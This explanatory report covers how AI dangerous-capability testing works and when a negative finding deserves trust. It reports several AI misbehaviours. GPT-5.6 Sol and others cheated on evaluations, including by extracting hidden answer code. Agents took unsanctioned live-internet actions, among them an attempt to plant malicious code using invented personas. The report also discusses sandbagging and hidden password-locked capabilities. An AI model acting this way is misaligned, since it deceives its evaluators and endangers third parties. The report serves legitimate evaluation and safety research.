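Suppose testers have a model for seven days. They need one day to set up and two days at the end to inspect transcripts, the records of what the model did. That leaves four days, or 96 hours, for runs. Between rounds they spend four hours finding out what went wrong and improving the setup, working in shifts around the clock. If one run takes t hours, they can complete

rounds = (96 + 4) / (t + 4), rounded down

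The extra 4 on top accounts for the last round, which needs no improvement after it. The table also shows a 28-day window with the same three days of overhead.

| One run takes | Rounds in 7 days | Improve-and-retry rounds after the first | Rounds in 28 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 minutes | 24 | 23 | 144 |
| 10 hours | 7 | 6 | 43 |
| 3 days | 1 | 0 | 7 |

With ten-minute runs, the number of rounds is limited by how quickly the testers can improve the setup. If they could do it instantly, they would have time for 576 rounds. With three-day runs, they see one set of results but can't act on it, because the one spare day is too short for another run. They would need a window of just over nine days for a single retry.

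More computers let a tester run more attempts at once, but they don't give the tester time to learn from failures and try again. If 100 copies of the three-day task run in parallel and each has an independent 2 percent chance of success, at least one will succeed about 87 percent of the time. But if all 100 copies lack a tool they need, they will all fail. The tester can also try 20 scaffolds side by side, but has to think of all 20 before seeing any failures. Palisade's engineers spent several weeks improving their hacking agent, partly by finding out which missing programs the model had tried to use.

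Parallel computing can shorten a single attempt only when the task can be split into independent parts. GPT-6 Astra needed 41 hours for OpenAI's browser attack, even with up to 64 copies of itself as assistants.

### What fits, by domain

| Test | Time for one attempt | Rounds in the seven-day example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology or chemistry questions | Minutes per question | About 20 |
| Biological design with software | Hours | Several |
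| AISI's hardest cyber range | 15 to 43 hours (medians for two models) | Two to five |
| A whole AI research project | Days to weeks | One at most |
| A laboratory trial with novices | Eight weeks | None |

A short testing window limits question sets the least. Testers can send a model hundreds of questions and score the answers automatically, which AISI described in 2024 as a common way to assess capabilities quickly. If each question in a set of 350 takes ten minutes and 50 run at a time, the set takes 70 minutes. Checking rejected answers by hand is slower but still feasible. The grader rejected about 61 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers to the 108 open-ended ProtocolQA questions, and an expert spending 20 minutes on each would need about 20 hours to check whether any were good.

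A short testing window leaves no time for laboratory trials in biology. The Active Site trial lasted eight weeks, not counting recruitment, so a developer deciding on a release usually has to rely on trials of older models. Those trials are more informative if the older model helped novices a lot, because a better model probably will too. If the older model helped them little, the new one might still help them much more. Chemistry has a similar problem, because a week is long enough to ask a model about a synthesis but often too short to carry one out.

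On AISI's hardest cyber range, the formula gives two rounds for GPT-6 Astra and five for the faster GPT-6.2 Astra. The number is lower in practice because half of all runs take longer than the median. Testers with little time may therefore choose smaller token budgets or shorter tasks, which hides capability in the longest attacks, where it is already hardest to measure with these tests.

In AI research, running the experiments uses up the testing window. The 3,000 GPU-hours that Epoch AI allowed each agent would take nearly 16 days on eight chips. On 64 chips they would take about 47 hours, but only if the agent could keep all 64 busy. A tester with a week might get one complete attempt and never learn whether a better scaffold would have stopped the agent from giving up early.

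### Why the two days for transcripts matter

It is tempting to save time by skipping the transcripts. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much that could change the result, because METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated its 50 percent time horizon in three ways:

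| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. The first may be too low, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks. The third credits the model with work it didn't do. METR still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

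Cyber testers have the same problem. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A full set of METR's runs has about 1,000 transcripts. Reading each one for ten minutes would take 167 hours, slightly more than ten people could do in the two inspection days if they worked eight hours a day. AISI has published tools for picking out suspicious runs, but someone still has to decide whether the model broke the rules or found an unexpected solution.

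### When testing stops

The seven-day example assumes that nothing interrupts the work. In late July 2026, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs. It had given the agents open internet access, as a real attacker would have, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in ten of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

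In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI ended all the runs within about an hour, and also disabled internal access to the most capable models.

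AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed how it designed its evaluations. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most testing could resume that week, about nine weeks after the discovery. During the pause, on 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

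AISI might not have tested those models in time anyway. The White House had reportedly asked both companies to withhold them from AISI until US authorities had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The US government reversed that request by 11 October, according to a newspaper report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). So a tester can lose the whole window for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the test. Developers interrupt testing too. In August, OpenAI tightened its restrictions on testing Astra while it paused some of the model's development (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*).

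The interruption mainly affected cyber testing, where agents need freedom to act. Written biology tests can usually continue because they give a model nothing to attack. AISI didn't stop its cyber work completely, and on 28 September it published results on GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in simulated attacks. The new controls may also have a lasting drawback, since an agent that can't download an unusual tool may fail a task that a real attacker's agent would complete. AISI wants to keep its ranges realistic, but to measure how much capability the restrictions hide, testers would have to run the same model with and without them.

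### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, on different terms.

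This kind of access has already changed an outside assessment of AI research risk. In August Anthropic published a Risk Report covering its models as of 15 July. With access to a private version and other internal data, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July, so a seven-day window would have been far too short for that work.

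OpenAI followed on 16 November with four outside groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will have six weeks from early December with a few models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

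Critics consider this much less than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes. She said that only two of the groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

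For hidden capability, what the assessments cover matters more than the access to messages. OpenAI's first round focuses on alignment and safeguards (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*), so it adds no testing time for cyberattacks, biology or chemistry. METR's part comes closest to capability testing, because METR can sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and repeat its own elicitation experiments, but its purpose is to look for misaligned behaviour. A group given six weeks to study deception may be no better able to build a hacking scaffold than a group given six days.

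### Which remedies help where

Earlier access helps most with long runs. Testers who receive a checkpoint a month before release can find faulty tools and choose a scaffold, then use the final week to confirm the result. But the checkpoint may be weaker than the finished model, so testers can infer little about the finished model from a low score, and the scaffold they chose may not suit it.

Late changes also need their own test. When AISI examined GPT-5.5 in April 2026, its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not verify the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

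Prepared scaffolds take up less of the window, and OpenAI's Codex guide for METR is an example. AISI has also released software for running tests, isolating agents and stopping once an estimate is precise enough. If preparation removes the whole set-up day from the example, the number of rounds rises from seven to eight for ten-hour runs but stays at one for three-day runs. Preparation therefore helps most with question sets and medium-length tasks, and it doesn't help with a research project that takes longer than the window.

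Testing internal models removes the release deadline and covers the period when a developer is already using the model, which matters most for AI research. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the attack arose much earlier in development. In principle, a developer could start an eight-week laboratory trial on an internal model, but it would have to let dozens of novices use an unreleased and possibly dangerous model, which few developers are likely to accept.

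Giving testers internal access doesn't necessarily inform the public sooner. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce bars the group from publishing results about internal-only models, although an OpenAI safety committee will receive the full findings. Under such terms, a tester who found a hazardous capability two months before release could warn the company but not its customers.

Continued testing after release is the only one of these remedies that easily allows for slow work. Zorz (2026) reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI published results on its hardest range on 1 December, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can respond to a late finding by adding safeguards or restricting access, but one that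 has published the weights can't take them back.

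## Where does a negative finding deserve least trust?

Short testing windows, missing tools and refusals can all make a capable model fail, so a failure is harder to interpret than a success. If a model breaks into a practice network and its transcript shows no cheating, testers know it can do at least that much, whereas a failure tells them only that it failed with one setup. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) therefore treats successes as lower bounds on capability and argues that tests cannot establish an upper bound.

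A failure is still evidence that a model lacks a capability, and it is strong evidence when a capable model would rarely fail the same test.

### How often would a capable model fail?

Here is an illustrative example. Before a test, the testers think there is a 30 percent chance that a model has a hazardous capability. A model without the capability fails the test 95 percent of the time and passes the other 5 percent by luck or through a flaw in the test. If a capable model fails with probability f, then after one failure

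P(capable) = 0.30f / (0.30f + 0.70 × 0.95)

| Chance that a capable model fails | Chance that the model is capable, after a failure |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 4% |
| 30% | 12% |
| 60% | 21% |
| 95% | 30% |

In the last row, a capable model fails as often as an incapable one, so a failure is no evidence that the model lacks the capability. Meta's buffer-overflow test came close to this, because GPT-4 Turbo scored almost zero on tasks it could solve with Naptime and repeated attempts.

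Repeating a weak test helps if the failures are independent. Three independent failures on the test that a capable model fails 60 percent of the time would lower the 21 percent chance to about 10 percent. If the model fails because it lacks a tool, it will fail all three times for the same reason, and the chance stays near 21 percent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes a similar point about experts who probe a model by hand. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, adjusting each to the last answer, has run one trial. A second trial requires a different expert or a fresh approach.

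Testers can estimate f by testing a positive control, Kaur's term for a reference model already known to have the capability. If the reference model fails half the time, another model's failure is weak evidence that it lacks the capability. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often the test detects the capability in them.

The failure rate of incapable models matters too. In one of Kaur's invented cases, a procedure succeeds on 90 percent of capable models and 10 percent of incapable ones, so a failure cuts the odds that the model is capable to a ninth. If the procedure instead succeeded on 85 percent of incapable models, a failure would cut those odds by only a third.

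The two Astra models are a rough positive control for AISI's Zero Energy range, and their successes make GPT-5.6 Sol's failures there informative about its capability. But a model far above the capability threshold can succeed despite a poor setup that would stop a model just above the threshold. A barely capable model would be a better control, though testers rarely have one.

### Seven warning signs

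Few developers publish f, but some features of a test suggest that it is high.

A negative finding is among the least trustworthy when the score is still rising at the budget limit, as it was for all ten models on AISI's hacking exercises. *Beyond Success Rate* replays finished Cybench runs as if they had stopped at $0.80 per task. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 18.8 points higher without that cap. GPT-5.5 scored only 2.6 points higher, because it had already finished most of the tasks it could solve before reaching the cap. DeepSeek v4 Pro seemed to gain almost nothing, but its original runs had a low spending limit, so there was little work beyond $0.80 to replay. McFadyen and colleagues also warn that turn limits and timeouts can make a score appear to have stopped rising.

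A negative finding also deserves less trust when the model failed because of tool errors or early stopping. Outsiders can sometimes detect such problems by comparing two testers' results. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* reports that, on part of RE-Bench, Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 and the newer Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24, while METR had scored Sonnet 3.6 at 0.51. Anthropic cautioned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. Even so, the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 differed by ten times as much as Anthropic's scores for the two models, and a reader who saw only Anthropic's scores would have had no reason to suspect that another tester had obtained a much higher one.

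Refusals are easier to check for. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by the research group FAR.AI, recommends testing a model both with and without its safeguards. A test with safeguards on cannot distinguish a model that lacks the knowledge to answer from one that refuses to.

A score also means little without a baseline from experts tested on equal terms. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared its biology and chemistry scores only with those of other Gemini models. When *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* added expert scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. That comparison wasn't fully equal either, because on the VCT the experts had to select every correct statement while the model had to pick only one.

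The easier format can also hide differences between models. OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59 percent on the VCT when they had to pick a single answer. When SecureBio required them to identify every correct statement, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent.

A model can score much lower when it gets only a few attempts at a task. AI Lab Watch notes that Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only AI research test, then recalculated the result with several attempts and got about 0.72. The number of attempts needed depends on how often the capability appears. If a model succeeds on one prompt in 100, 299 independent prompts have a 95 percent chance of revealing the capability. If it succeeds on one in 10,000, testers would need nearly 30,000 prompts for the same chance, and more if many of the prompts were rewordings of one another.

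A negative finding deserves less trust if testers haven't trained the model on the task, because prompting alone may not reveal everything it can do. In *The Elicitation Game*, researchers trained models to show certain capabilities only when given a password, then tried to bring out those capabilities without it. Further training worked best. Showing the model a few examples or writing the start of its answer worked moderately well, and directly altering its internal activity worked less well.

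The last sign that a negative finding deserves little trust is a proxy that is easier or narrower than the harm. A narrow proxy can miss a capability entirely, as when a protein test is used to represent all of chemistry. Failing an easy proxy is reassuring, since a model that can't do the easy version probably can't do the real task, but once a model passes, the developer needs another reason to call it safe. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 matched or beat the experts on three of four biology tests and was nearing the maximum on the fourth. OpenAI still placed it below High, and AI Lab Watch objected that the company had not explained why or said what result would have changed its decision.

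The table applies the signs to the four domains. Where no one has published a direct measurement, the entry is a judgement.

| Warning sign | Cyber | Biology | Chemistry | AI research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score still rising at the budget limit | Yes, on hacking exercises and for some models on ranges | Probably not on question sets; unknown for design tasks | Unknown | Likely on long projects, which few testers can afford |
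| Tool errors or early stopping | Common in older setups and some recent ones | Rare on question sets; possible in design tasks | Possible wherever a model works without chemistry software | Common: agents stop early or drop a sound method |
| Refusals | Some, unless testers remove the safeguards | Large: up to 27 points on one test | Probably similar to biology; few separate figures | Rare |
| No expert baseline on equal terms | Partly: AISI timed experts on about a third of its tasks | Good for most question sets; weaker for design tasks | AISI has one for its questions; little else is public | Often unequal: agents get less time or money than people |
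| Few attempts | Seldom on short exercises; more often on ranges | Usually a few; a novice could not use many anyway | Seldom reported | Often a single run of a whole project |
| No task-specific training | Usually; OpenAI's gpt-oss study is an exception | Usually, with the same exception | Usually; gpt-oss had some chemistry data but no separate test | Usually, though models have much general practice at programming |
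| Proxy easier or narrower than the harm | No live defenders | Written answers instead of bench work | Biology tests instead of chemistry tests | Set tasks instead of choosing what to study |

A single sign can make a finding worthless, so counting the signs in a column would be misleading. A hacking test without a command line is a poor basis for a negative finding even if it has an expert baseline and a hundred attempts.

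A negative finding deserves little trust when it comes from one run of a whole research project, or from a biological design task where the model lacked software any scientist would use. It also deserves little trust if it is about chemistry but based on biology tests, or about long cyberattacks but based on runs that stopped at a small budget. A failure on a short hacking exercise deserves much more trust if the model had tools, many attempts and a large budget, and comparable models succeeded in the same setup.

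Readers often can't check for these signs. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025) looked at what eight developers had disclosed about elicitation for their leading models. It found some details from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and none from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. The review of biology and chemistry reports covered only the first three companies, and none of their reports gave full elicitation details or specified which results would have overturned its conclusion.

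### Can testing show that a model lacks a capability?

For Redwood Research, the purpose of a capability evaluation is to find an upper bound on the harm a model could do. Testers choose a measure of harm and a proxy task, try to get the best possible performance on the proxy, and use the result to estimate that bound. For human misuse, the testers act as a "bounding adversary", at least as capable as the people who might misuse the model.

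That comparison can go out of date when other people's methods improve. If the weights are secure, the developer can re-run the tests as scaffolds and training methods improve, and respond if the scores rise.

Redwood also distinguishes what people can get a model to do from what the model might do on its own once deployed. The model's own behavior is harder to bound, even with task-specific training. Redwood worries mainly about "boring failures". Human demonstrations are expensive, so a developer may have too few to train the model well. A future model might also learn during a month-long task in a way that no shorter training exercise brings out.

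Redwood suggests hiding a skill on purpose and checking whether elicitation recovers it, much as *The Elicitation Game* did. This measures how good the elicitation is, but only up to a level of performance someone has already seen, so it can't show whether the model has a skill nobody has observed.

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI), are more sceptical. They argue that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out a model's full ability, and cite Google's Naptime re-run as an example. They add that a model which narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might learn what it lacks while attempting the task. Their earlier paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), identifies an assumption that developers often leave unstated: that if testers can't get a model to do well on proxy tasks, it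 probably has no dangerous capabilities.

Barnett and Thiergart think that testers could in principle rule out misuse of an existing model if they were better than any attacker at finding dangerous uses. In their view, testers can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not states, and current tests fall short of the standard. This reasoning doesn't cover AI systems acting on their own, because a system might use abilities that no tester had found.

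Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how one could argue that a model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Theirs starts by defining a threat, such as a "technical non-expert", ranked below a cybersecurity apprentice, who uses the model to find flaws in critical infrastructure. They recommend testing the easiest kinds of harmful attack first, since a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

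The testers then choose hacking exercises as proxies for the threat, and measure how well non-experts and apprentices do without the model. They improve the prompts, tools and training until they see no more spurious failures and further work adds little. They also set the threshold conservatively, so that a modest later improvement won't make the model dangerous. *Safety Cases* (2024) lists similar conditions, including that the model still fails after training on the proxy tasks.

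Goemans and colleagues also list ways the argument could fail. A state might train the model on a private collection of software flaws that the testers don't have. A company eager to release a model has a reason to choose tasks that the model does badly on. An independent reviewer could catch biased task selection, but would have no way of knowing about a state's secret collection of flaws.

No test can show that a model will fail with every scaffold anyone ever invents, but a developer rarely needs to show that much. A developer can test a narrower claim, such as that a novice with a chat window can't use this model to attack a power company in the next six months, and can repeat the test when the six months are over.

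The dispute is then mostly about how large the safety margin should be and how strong an attacker the testers can imitate. Past re-runs are the best guide to the margin. If better prompts and larger budgets have added at most 12 points to similar tests, a margin of 20 seems reasonable. No usable margin would have covered the 98 points that Naptime and repeated attempts together added, so a margin can't make up for missing tools. Testers have to fix known faults first and use the margin for those they haven't thought of.

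The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI takes this approach. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, it requires elicitation that matches the abilities of potential misusers. It also requires risk levels with built-in safety margins (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*). Developers who sign accept that they will often need state-of-the-art methods, unless less advanced ones can "conclusively" rule out the risk (*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025)).

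Testers can imitate a defined adversary most easily in AI research, where the main user is the developer. In biology, they can recruit novices, but they can only estimate what an expert team could do with years to prepare. In cyber, a large testing team can plausibly outperform a small criminal group, but the abilities of the best state hackers are secret.

A model can also score low because it deliberately underperforms. Mahran (2026) proves in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that no test of behaviour alone can detect a model that exactly imitates a weaker one.

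By 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had stopped claiming that their best models lacked dangerous biological capabilities and relied on safeguards instead, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had predicted that arguments that models lacked dangerous capabilities would eventually fail as models improved. For leading models in biology, developers still use such arguments only for higher capability levels, such as OpenAI's Critical, where the tests are newer and the warning scores are provisional.

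### The chance of an error and its cost

A negative finding that is probably correct can still be too risky to act on. In the illustrative example, the better test leaves a 4 percent chance that the model is capable. That may be acceptable if an error would lead to a few thefts that banks could reverse, but not if it would lead to an epidemic.

Kaur turns this into a rule. Let L be the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of delaying a safe one. Release is then reasonable only if

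P(capable) / P(not capable) ≤ 1/L

After a failure on the better test, the odds that the model is capable are about 0.045, so release is reasonable if releasing a capable model is up to 22 times as bad as a needless delay. After a failure on the weaker test, the odds are 0.27, and release is reasonable only up to 3.7 times.

If the dangerous error is 100 times as bad as a delay, the testers would need two independent failures on the better test or nine on the weaker one. Improving the test would probably take fewer resources than repeating it, especially since nine failures with the same setup are unlikely to be independent.

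The domains differ in how much harm a missed capability could do, as well as in the quality of their tests. A missed biological capability could lead to many deaths, and an outbreak can't be patched like software. A missed cyber capability could also be very harmful, for instance in an attack on hospitals, but defenders can often fix the flaw and restore the systems. If tests missed a capability in AI research, the developer would probably notice within months that its own work had sped up. Until then, it might protect the model's weights too lightly and have less time to prepare for the models that follow.

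A finding that is less likely to be wrong can therefore be the one to re-test first, if an error in it would do more harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a biology finding has a 4 percent chance of being wrong and the error would do 1,000 units of harm, while an AI research finding has a 21 percent chance of being wrong and the error would do 100. The expected harm is 40 units for the biology finding and 21 for the AI research finding, so the biology finding deserves more attention.

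A tester with limited money might sensibly re-test a cyber finding first, even if a mistake there would do less harm, because a few hundred hacking runs at $10 each cost less than one day of a large laboratory trial.
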